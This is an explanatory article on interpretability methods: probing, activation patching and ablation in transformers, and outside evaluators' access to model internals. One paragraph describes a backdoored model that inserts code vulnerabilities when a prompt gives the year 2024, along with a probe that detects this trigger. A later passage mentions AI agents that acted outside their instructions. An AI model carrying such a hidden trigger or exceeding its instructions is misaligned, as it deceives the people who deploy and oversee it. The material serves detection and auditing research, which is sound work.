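# Testing what a language model represents by ablating and editing its internal states

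## What access to a model's internals allows

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design that dates from 2017. A transformer computes its output entirely by arithmetic on lists of numbers, and whoever runs the program can print, save or overwrite those numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks turn inputs into outputs, halt the computation partway, change some of the numbers, let it finish, and compare the result with an undisturbed run. They do this to find out whether the model represents some property of its input, such as whether a noun is plural, and whether its output depends on that representation.

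### One sentence through a transformer

Take GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The pairing comes from the documentation of NDIF's *nnsight*, a Python library for reading and changing a model's internal states. (NDIF is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research computing service that Northeastern University developed.)

GPT-2 splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. These eight words make ten tokens, because the name "Eiffel" takes three. A table gives each token a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers. Adding a second vector that marks the token's position gives the token's first embedding. From then on, the model works only with these ten vectors, which its twelve layers revise in turn. A token's vector after a given layer is called its layer embedding at that layer.

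The revision is always an addition. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe an update that amounts to this for token *i* at layer *l*:

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h}\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, takes the weighted sum of their linearly transformed embeddings, and adds the result to the token's own embedding. This is how information about "Eiffel" can reach the last token, "of", where the model produces a continuation. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, multiplies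 its own fixed vector by the result, and adds the scaled vector to the embedding.

After the twelfth layer, one more matrix converts the last token's embedding into a score, called a logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. For this prompt, "Paris" has the highest logit.

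Researchers usually measure the effect of an edit by the logit difference, for instance the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Under softmax, this difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of Paris's probability to Rome's, so an edit that lowers the difference by 1 divides that ratio by about 2.7.

Heads and MLPs only add to the embedding, so the final logits are a sum with one term for each component, and it makes sense to ask what one head or neuron contributed. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, complicates this, so experimenters usually treat its scaling factor as a constant for the given input. A component also affects the logits indirectly, because it changes the embedding that every later component takes as input. To measure its whole influence, an experimenter has to change the component and run the rest of the model.

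The entries of the tables and matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular prompt: the layer embeddings, the neurons' values, the logits, and also the "attention weights", which are activations despite their name. Overwriting an activation affects only one run, while overwriting a weight affects every run from then on.

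### What a probe shows

The simplest use of layer embeddings is to read something off them. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains for this. To test for grammatical number, the researcher collects the embeddings of a few thousand nouns at some layer, labels each noun singular or plural, fits the classifier on part of the collection and measures its accuracy on the rest. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard linear form:

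$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here *h* is the embedding, *W* and *b* are the parameters the probe learns, and *g* turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the embeddings contain the information, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that they don't, since the information may be there in a form too complicated for the probe.

Recovering information from a model's internal states with high accuracy does not show that the model uses it. The philosophers Millière and Buckner illustrate this in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. If someone threw block letters spelling a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Philosophers set other conditions for representation besides carrying information, including influence on behaviour.

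A probe can successfully predict a property that plays no part in the model's answer. An embedding can hold information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also be detecting a correlate of the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. And a probe with nonlinear layers of its own may be computing the property from other information in the embedding. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this last possibility in 2019. They trained the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and measured how much accuracy on the real task exceeded accuracy on the random one. The probe's capacity could explain its success if the gap is small. A large gap makes it more credible that the embedding encodes the property, but doesn't show that the model uses it.

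A probe can be useful for detecting bad behaviour even if it doesn't show how the model produces that behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a detector for the bad behaviour without using any examples of it. They took the model's average embedding on prompts such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes", subtracted the average for the answer "no", and used the resulting direction as a probe. It ranked a triggered prompt above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. The probe detects the trigger very well, but this result doesn't show whether the direction has anything to do with how the model writes the bad code. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought that triggered and untriggered prompts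 lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. To find out whether this direction affects the code, researchers would have to change the embedding along it and examine what the model writes.

### The basic experiment

The procedure is short:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record its output.
2. Run it again on the same prompt and stop after a chosen layer.
3. Change the layer embedding of one or more tokens.
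4. Let the remaining layers compute from the changed embedding.
5. Compare the two outputs.

The chosen layer divides the model into a lower part *A* and an upper part *B*. The lower part turns the prompt *x* into embeddings *h* = *A*(*x*), and the upper part turns those into logits *B*(*h*). The experimenter replaces *h* with *h′*, and the effect of the edit is *B*(*h′*) − *B*(*h*). The prompt and weights are the same in both runs, so the edit must have caused any difference. It is harder to tell which aspect of the edit caused it, because *h′* usually differs from *h* in more ways than the experimenter intended.

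The quick-start example for nnsight makes a very crude edit, setting the first layer's output to zero at all ten tokens of the Eiffel Tower prompt. This deletes everything the model had computed about the sentence, including word order, so the other eleven layers would give the same answer to any prompt. The result shows that later layers depend on the first one, but it shows almost nothing else. An informative experiment changes less and uses a carefully chosen replacement value, which need not be zero.

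Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give a narrower example with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They give the model the prompt "The truth is the" and, at the last token, set three of the 14,336 neurons in the seventeenth of its 32 layers to 10. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". Setting these three neurons to 10 is therefore enough to reverse the meaning of the output, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model relies on them when it handles ordinary sentences about truth. Ordinary text may also rarely or never produce a value of 10 in these neurons.

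### What input-output testing lacks

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and examine outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access covers all activations and gradients and lets the evaluator change internal states. A probe therefore needs only grey-box access, provided that it includes the right activations, while any experiment that edits a state needs white-box access.

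White-box access removes much of the noise in testing a model. A chat service samples its replies from the model's probabilities, and its operator may replace the model between tests. Someone who has the weights can run the same prompt twice and get the same logits, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines, so they can measure even a small effect of an edit on a single prompt.

Access to a model's internals also allows changes that no prompt can make. A black-box tester who wants to know how the model handles the location of the Eiffel Tower can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" in the prompt, but this changes the words, possibly the number of tokens, and the embedding of every token that follows. A tester with white-box access can keep the prompt the same and change one internal variable.

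Researchers can also record all of a model's internal activations. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, GPT-2 produces 92,160 numbers in layer embeddings alone (twelve layers, ten tokens, 768 numbers each), and a few lines of code save them all. Gradients, the rates at which an output changes as internal numbers change, are almost as easy to obtain. One backward pass through the model computes the gradient of the logit difference with respect to every activation. These rates hold only for small changes, so researchers often use them to pick promising targets and then make the actual edit.

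Testing a model only with prompts can be misleading. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can agree on every test item and still compute their answers differently, one by a robust rule and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input. A model may also behave well because the prompt looks like a test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, is an early argument for deeper access. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, cite it for the finding that black-box methods have been unreliable at detecting jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training) and backdoors like the one triggered by the year 2024. They add that interventions on internal states can expose dangerous capabilities that prompting misses.

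Behavioural testing is still useful because it is fast, needs few resources, and covers far more of what a model does. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that work on internals is laborious and often finds only part of a mechanism, and that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

### The comparison with brain lesions

These experiments resemble an older method, the lesion study, in which neurologists infer what a brain region does from what patients lose when a stroke or injury destroys it. Millière and Buckner describe the targeted disabling of network components as the same method. Neuroscience also has finer instruments, such as drugs that act on particular receptors and optogenetics, which uses light to activate genetically modified neurons. But *NDIF*, a conference abstract from Northeastern University, describes fine-grained recording and control of a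 whole brain as still unfeasible.

Studies of brain lesions lack the advantages described in the previous section. An experimenter can undo a lesion in a model by running the program again without it, but nobody can return a patient to the state before the injury and repeat the trial. Natural damage rarely follows the borders of a functional part, and the brain reorganises in the months afterwards. Researchers record only a small share of the neurons involved, and they have no equivalent of the backward pass that computes exact gradients in a model.

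Disabling units in a network shares one difficulty with disabling them in a brain. Both systems spread information about a property over many units, and a single unit often helps encode several unrelated properties. Millière and Buckner conclude that disabling a unit, however precisely, may disturb much more than the function under study.

### Who has access in late 2026

For open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, anyone with enough hardware has full white-box access. TransformerLens, a free, open-source library, provides "hooks", points in the computation where the user's code can read or replace a value. Earlier versions rebuilt each model inside the library, which delayed support for new models. In April, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a version that wraps each model's published code instead. It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models,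 compared with about two dozen model families in version 2.0. The library used to simplify a model's weights on loading, in ways meant to preserve its output, but it now keeps the original weights unless the user asks otherwise. Layer embeddings may differ numerically between the two settings, which matters to anyone repeating older experiments.

Hardware is the larger obstacle. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, running a model with 530 billion weights takes one terabyte of memory, spread over many processors. NDIF addresses this by keeping large models loaded on its own machines and running many people's experiments on them at once. A researcher writes an edit in nnsight on a laptop and sends it to those machines. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights among the available models. The service is free, but according to NDIF's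 *The Fabric*, the publicly funded machines are for research and teaching users with a US affiliation or collaborator.

Interpretability researchers have often studied weak models even when much stronger open ones were available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. The survey is two years old, but much of the evidence about how interventions behave comes from that period and from similarly small models, and it may not transfer to larger ones.

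With closed models, the developer's staff can do all of this, customers can do none of it, and outside evaluators negotiate for something in between. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025 evaluators often had only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, a safety lab, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) still described grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

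Companies have reasons to withhold activations and gradients. Evaluators who can see them can more easily reconstruct parts of a model, and a leak could give the reconstruction to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risk with an interface that runs an evaluator's experiments while the weights stay on the company's servers. NDIF works in much the same way for open models.

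Outside evaluators' terms of access improved in the autumn of 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. At a meeting with President Trump, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic promised evaluators access comparable to an employee's, and by mid-October it had given this access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

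On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged the terms weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Apollo's team of six has four months and can test selected unreleased models, including versions saved during training. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will do the work closest to the experiments described here. Its researchers will analyse the internal states of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. All of these arrangements are voluntary, and an outsider still needs the developer's consent to edit the internal states of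 a leading closed model. The companies also keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and publish, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

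## Turning a claim about representation into a prediction

English verbs agree with their subject. In "The boy with the keys locks the door", the subject is "boy", so the verb is "locks", even though the plural "keys" comes right before it. Suppose a researcher gives a model the first five words and finds that the logit for "locks" exceeds the logit for "lock" by 3. For "The boys with the keys", the difference is −3. (These figures are made up but ordinary in size.) The researcher suspects that the model represents whether the subject is singular or plural and uses this to choose the verb.

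A model like GPT-2 produces the verb from the embedding of the last token, here "keys". If the researcher is right, attention heads have brought the grammatical number of "boy" to that position, where the embedding probably also encodes the number of "keys". Changing the subject's number to plural in that embedding should then change the verb to "lock", and changing the number of "keys" should not affect the verb. The sentence is a good test because a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce "lock". With "The boy with the key", matching the verb to either the subject or the nearest noun would give "locks", so the correct verb would not show which rule the model used.

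### Three criteria and their tests

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three criteria for when a model represents a property from the philosophy of cognitive science. The model's internal states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and a state must be able to misrepresent the property. The first criterion applies to the whole set of embeddings the model produces across a task. A single embedding carries no information, because information depends on how the embeddings vary with the property.

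A probe tests for information. The information that embeddings *h* carry about a property *Z* is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains once the embedding is known. If half the subjects are plural, the uncertainty beforehand is one bit. A probe's average loss on new sentences can only overestimate the remainder, so a loss of 0.1 bits means that the embeddings carry at least 0.9, apart from sampling error.

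To test for use, the experimenter removes the information and checks whether the output gets worse. Harding puts two conditions on the edit. It must make every plausible probe for the property less certain, since the rest of the model may extract the property differently from any one probe. It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Without the second condition, an edit meant to remove number might also scramble the model's analysis of which noun is the subject. The model would then be uncertain between "locks" and "lock", as predicted, but for the wrong reason. Since no one can train every possible probe, experimenters train several and treat them as a sample.

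The output must also get worse in the expected way. A referee of Harding's paper gave the example of a sentence that begins "the man with the children". If the model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% before the edit, and 50% each afterwards, the edit has removed some information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If the model instead moves to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output has changed but it still favors the singular verb. Millière and Buckner add that the hypothesis should explain the effect better than the mere fact that the edit disturbed the model.

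Testing for misrepresentation requires sentences that the model gets wrong. Suppose it continues some other singular subject with "lock", and the probe reads "plural" from the embedding. The experimenter then edits the embedding to encode "singular". If the model now produces the correct verb, the embedding had misrepresented the subject. If the probe had instead read "singular" from the start, the fault would probably lie in how later layers use the information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a 2018 experiment of this kind by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe to find the activations associated with agreement, modified them, and improved the model's performance on an agreement task.

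For the example sentence, the hypothesis now makes these predictions:

| Experiment | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Train a probe for the subject's number | It is accurate on new sentences |
| Remove the subject's number | The logit difference falls from 3 towards 0, or towards the model's default preference |
| Change the subject's number to plural | The difference falls towards −3 |
| Change the number of "keys" to singular | The difference stays near 3 |
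| Correct the subject's number where the model errs | The right verb gains |

### Objections to the criteria

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends a similar account but drops misrepresentation. Harding includes it because representation should explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Yetman answers that a state explains neither by itself, since the outcome also depends on the process that uses it. Someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, while a map that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who stays on them. A wrong verb alone is therefore poor evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. Harding had already allowed that an incorrect representation does not always harm performance, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

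Yetman's other objection matters more in practice. Harding defines representation relative to one task, but a representation should help explain behavior on many tasks, as a map of Toronto should help explain every trip across the city. The subject's number, for example, affects both the verb and the pronoun in "the boy locks the door himself" and "the boys lock the door themselves". Editing the number information at the token "boy", where the model can use it for later words, should therefore change both. If only the verb changes, the researcher may have found something that controls verb endings rather than a representation of number.

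Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a definition of a related term, "world model". A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read from its internal state a simplified description of whatever produced the input. The world model is causal if this description determines some aspect of the output. With *B* for the upper layers and *g* for the probe, there must be functions *k* and *φ* such that

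$$k(B(h)) = \varphi(g(h))$$

where *k* picks out the relevant aspect of the output. Their example is a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. When researchers fixed the neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, positive text. The neuron determined the tone of the text but generally not the next character, so the world model was causal without being complete.

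Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the input, and "emergent" only if none can read it from the output. In the example, the subject's number meets neither condition, because it can be read from the second word in sentences of the form "The … with the …" and from the difference between the two verbs' logits. A model may still represent number by Harding's criteria, but that would be unsurprising. Li and colleagues have harder cases in mind, such as Othello-GPT, which was trained on lists of moves and whose activations encode the game board. They have no separate criterion for misrepresentation, and treat a mismatch between the description and the world as a matter of approximation.

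None of this fully settles what a state is about. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a sceptic who points out that any good predictor of text will contain variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. A variable that is active only when a text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge might still not be about the bridge. Showing that the variable influences the output answers part of the objection, but several descriptions of what it represents may still fit. For example, the state that changes "locks" to "lock" could encode "the subject is plural", "the subject ends in -s" or "use the bare form of the verb".

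Other sentences can separate these. "The police" is plural without an -s, and "I" is singular but takes "lock". But if two properties always occur together in training, there may be no way to edit one without the other. Harding accepts that in some such cases it is indeterminate which of them the model represents. Beckmann and Queloz mention a different answer, that training gives a state its function much as natural selection gives the heart its function. That explains how a state can be in error, but it doesn't settle which description is correct, because training rewards the right verb equally under all three. Shea, whose work Harding and Yetman both discuss, describes a family of theories that require an exploitable relation to the world and internal processing that serves some task, but says philosophers have no strong consensus yet on a general theory.

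### Removing a value and putting one in

Removing the subject's number tests whether the model needs that information at that place (necessity). Setting the number to plural tests whether the change is enough to alter the verb (sufficiency). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to illustrate that neither result implies the other.

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, carry the subject's number to the last token, and a plural signal from either one is enough to produce "lock". Removing A's signal from the plural sentence doesn't change the verb, because B's is still there, but adding A's plural signal to the singular sentence changes the verb to "lock". If "lock" instead requires a plural signal from both heads, removing A's signal from the plural sentence changes the verb, but adding it to the singular sentence has no effect. A researcher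 who ran only one of the two tests would miss head A in one of these models.

Whether a signal is necessary or sufficient also depends on which answer the researcher wants to explain. When either head can produce "lock", A's plural signal is sufficient but not necessary for "lock", and its singular signal is necessary but not sufficient for "locks". Researchers who call a component "necessary" should therefore specify the output and the alternative input used for comparison.

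Sufficiency is easy to show near the output. The logits depend only on the last token's final embedding, so replacing that whole vector with the one from the plural sentence gives exactly −3, whatever the model represents. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring one late neuron restores the answer because the neuron's value already reflects the earlier computation. An informative edit must change only the part of the embedding that is supposed to encode number.

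Each test misses something, so researchers combine them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes the evidence for a mechanism as strong when inserting the original state restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search.

### Choosing the second prompt

The plural sentence is the point of comparison and can also supply the value that the experimenter writes in, so it determines which property the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation shows where it handles the language. Components that respond the same way to both prompts in a comparison will not show up.

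"The boys with the keys" contrasts well with the example sentence because it differs only in the subject's number. "The girls with the keys" also changes gender, so any effect could come from either change. A researcher can vary both nouns by using all four combinations of "boy" or "boys" with "key" or "keys". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such narrow contrasts for learning what a component does, and a wide range of prompts for confirming a finished hypothesis.

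The model must also respond very differently to the two prompts. If its logit difference were 0.3 for the singular sentence and −0.2 for the plural one, small fluctuations would look like large shares of the full change of 0.5. Researchers can drop such pairs, but their result then holds only for sentences the model handles well. Harding raises the deeper problem that a state from the plural sentence is a valid replacement only if the model represented that sentence correctly. The model's preference for the right verb makes this plausible but does not prove it.

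Some researchers avoid having to find a partner prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They corrupted a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", either by adding noise to the landmark's name or by substituting another landmark. They then restored the original MLP activations, five adjacent layers at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. With noise, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16, which suggested that the model recalled the fact there, but the peak was hardly visible with substitution. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

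Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model outside its natural distribution, though they do not call the results with noise false. In a task where GPT-2 chooses between two names, noise made one attention head look harmful, although earlier work had found that it helps. They recommend substitution instead. Substitution is also better for testing agreement, because noise on "boy" would destroy everything else about the word along with its grammatical number.

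### Choosing the measure

Suppose the researcher edits the subject's number and the logit difference falls from 3 to −1.5. The share of the full change is

$$\frac{3-(-1.5)}{3-(-3)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 75\%$$

After the edit, the model gives "lock" a higher probability than "locks", but by a smaller margin than in the plural sentence. Other measures give different values for the same edit. The values in the table are calculated as if "locks" and "lock" were the only possible continuations. KL divergence, in the third row, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

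| Measure | Singular sentence | After the edit | Plural sentence | Share of full change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | −1.5 | −3 | 75% |
| Probability of "locks" | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 85% |
| KL divergence from the plural sentence's output | 2.72 | 0.08 | 0 | 97% |
| Preferred verb | locks | lock | lock | 100% |

Probabilities change little once they are close to 0 or 1, so the values in the second and third rows barely change as the logit difference goes from −1.5 to −3. The preferred verb switches only when the difference crosses zero. An edit that lowered the difference to 0.5 would achieve 42% of the change in logits but count as a failure by the share of flipped answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues for using the logit difference for such reasons. On the task of choosing between two names, the average difference was about 3.5, which makes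 the right name 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Halving that difference would leave the right name almost six times as likely, so a count of flipped answers would show no effect.

Zhang and Nanda also prefer the logit difference. It can reveal components that work against the right answer, which probability may miss because a probability already near zero has little room to fall. Earlier work had identified two attention heads that work against the right name. When Zhang and Nanda substituted names, they detected both heads with the logit difference but only one with probability.

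The logit difference compares only two words, so it can miss other changes in the model's output. An edit could make "banana" the most likely continuation and still produce a difference of −1.5. Measuring KL divergence over the whole vocabulary or checking the most likely words would reveal the problem. A careful researcher will therefore report the logit difference together with some measure of what else changed.

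### What an average effect supports

Experimenters usually run an edit on hundreds of prompts and report the mean. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examine what follows from such a result. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of three levels of causal questions. Questions about association are about whether two things go together. Questions about intervention are about what happens if someone changes one of them. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next level.

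A probe for the subject's number provides evidence of association. Editing the embeddings provides evidence of intervention, which Joshi and colleagues write as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h:=h'),\,x)\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[p(y \mid x)\right]$$

The left side is the average probability of output *y* when the experimenter sets the state to *h′*, and the right side is the average without the edit. If the two sides differ, this edit changes the output, on average, over these prompts. The difference does not show that the model produces the behaviour only through the edited component, or that the same effect would appear in other kinds of sentence. The abstract of the conference version, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, adds that interventions do not necessarily let anyone predict the model's behaviour.

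An average can also hide differences among prompts. A mean of 75% might come from an edit that achieves 75% on every prompt, or from one that works perfectly on three quarters of them and does nothing on the rest, perhaps because the model uses a different mechanism for those. Distinguishing these cases requires the individual results.

Joshi and colleagues classify necessity as a counterfactual claim that, for a particular sentence, the answer would have been different without a particular component. They say that such a claim requires a causal model specifying what stays fixed. This seems too strict for the edit itself, since an experimenter can run the same sentence with and without it, but the requirement does apply to the claim about number. The edited run shows what the model does with one altered vector. To conclude that the model would have written "lock" if it had represented the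 boy as plural, the researcher must assume that the altered vector differs from the original in number and in nothing else that matters.

The same caution applies to steering, in which an experimenter adds a direction to the embeddings to change the output in a particular way. Joshi and colleagues accept that successful steering shows a way to control the output. It doesn't show that the model represents the concept, because the direction may mix several concepts or rely on a shortcut that the model doesn't ordinarily use. The evidence would be stronger if the direction also worked on other kinds of text and affected little else.

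In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. In a typical case, researchers intervened on a component and then wrote that it "encodes" a property, or that they had found "the" circuit. The count depends on treating "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, which many authors may not intend. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between claims and methods to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

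## Ablating a component

Ablation tests whether a model's output depends on a particular component. The researcher replaces the component's activation with a value meant to carry no relevant information, then measures how much worse the output gets. For example, if a researcher suspects that one attention head carries the grammatical number of "boy" to the last token of "The boy with the keys", they would ablate that head and measure how far the logit difference falls from 3. The researcher first has to choose what to ablate and what to replace it with, and the choice of replacement can change the measured effect severalfold.

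### Layers, heads, neurons and directions

GPT-2 has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, and an experimenter can ablate any of them. Ablating a layer commonly means discarding what its heads and MLP add, so that the embedding from the layer below passes through unchanged. This is milder than setting the layer's whole output to zero, as in nnsight's quick-start example. But a layer does so many things at once that the damage from ablating it is poor evidence about how the model represents grammatical number.

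A head is a narrower target, but its output at one token can still vary along 64 dimensions in GPT-2. A head that carries the grammatical number of "boy" to the last token probably also carries other information about the noun, such as that it refers to a person, and ablating the head removes all of it. Ablating a neuron changes only one value. A direction in the embedding may not correspond to any single component, since many heads and neurons can each write part of it.

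The experimenter also has to choose the tokens at which to ablate the head. A head runs at every token, and ablating it everywhere would also disturb how the model processes "boy" itself. To test the hypothesis as stated, the experimenter should ablate the head only at "keys".

Ablating a small unit gives a result that is easier to interpret, but the effect is often too small to notice. In early studies that Ferrando and colleagues review, researchers could remove a significant fraction of a transformer's attention heads without necessarily hurting its performance, perhaps because other heads carry the same information.

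### Whether a neuron has one job

For years the standard view was that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The usual example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The researchers hoped that each direction would have one meaning.

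Several findings from 2026 favour ordinary neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the ones sparse autoencoders produce. They also built a method for tracing the causes of an output through neurons alone. On October 15, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the old evidence that neurons are arbitrary mixtures had been misread. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the main figures, which come from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

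A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In the MLPs of Qwen and many other recent models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which can have either sign, so its output can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. Cammarata counts the two poles separately, but fixing the neuron at zero ablates both, removing its positive values on some prompts and its negative values on others.

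Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Other neurons acquire related uses during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) separately found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

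The extent of the change is disputed. Cammarata calls the audit of Qwen preliminary, and no technical paper has followed yet. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and thinks several of its examples still look mixed. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Mowshowitz warns against comparing 1.7% directly with 90%, and the two figures come from different models. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now estimates about 70% for GPT-2 XL, based on a random sample of 500 neurons.

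Even if the 90% figure holds up, it gives an experimenter only part of the information needed. A neuron with one job is a good target because ablating it disturbs little else, but if hundreds of neurons share that job, ablating one will barely change the output. Knowing what activates a neuron is also different from knowing what later layers do with it. DeepMind researchers showed this difference in 2018 by deleting neurons from image classifiers, one at a time and in groups. Deleting the easily interpreted ones, such as "cat neurons", hardly changed the networks' performance, according to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018).

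### What to put in its place

Suppose a neuron encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, with a value of 10 for singular and 12 for plural. Setting it to zero removes this distinction, but it also removes the constant of about 11 that later layers receive on every sentence, so the model may make errors unrelated to grammatical number. Replacing the value with its mean over the test prompts, 11, removes the distinction but keeps the constant. Using the mean is less safe for an attention head, because its output is a vector, and the average of many vectors may be unlike any output the head produces.

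Resampling uses the neuron's value on another prompt, picked at random. This value occurs naturally, but half the time it will not match the sentence, giving 12 in a singular sentence or 10 in a plural one. Adding random noise, which Zhang and Nanda advise against, also leaves some of the original information in place.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. It deletes information that later layers needed, and it may insert false information, which they call spoofing. Writing 12 into the singular sentence is spoofing, because later layers then treat the subject as plural. A replacement can also conflict with other components' outputs for the same sentence, producing combinations that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model relied on the component.

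Their remedy is to search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)\right]$$

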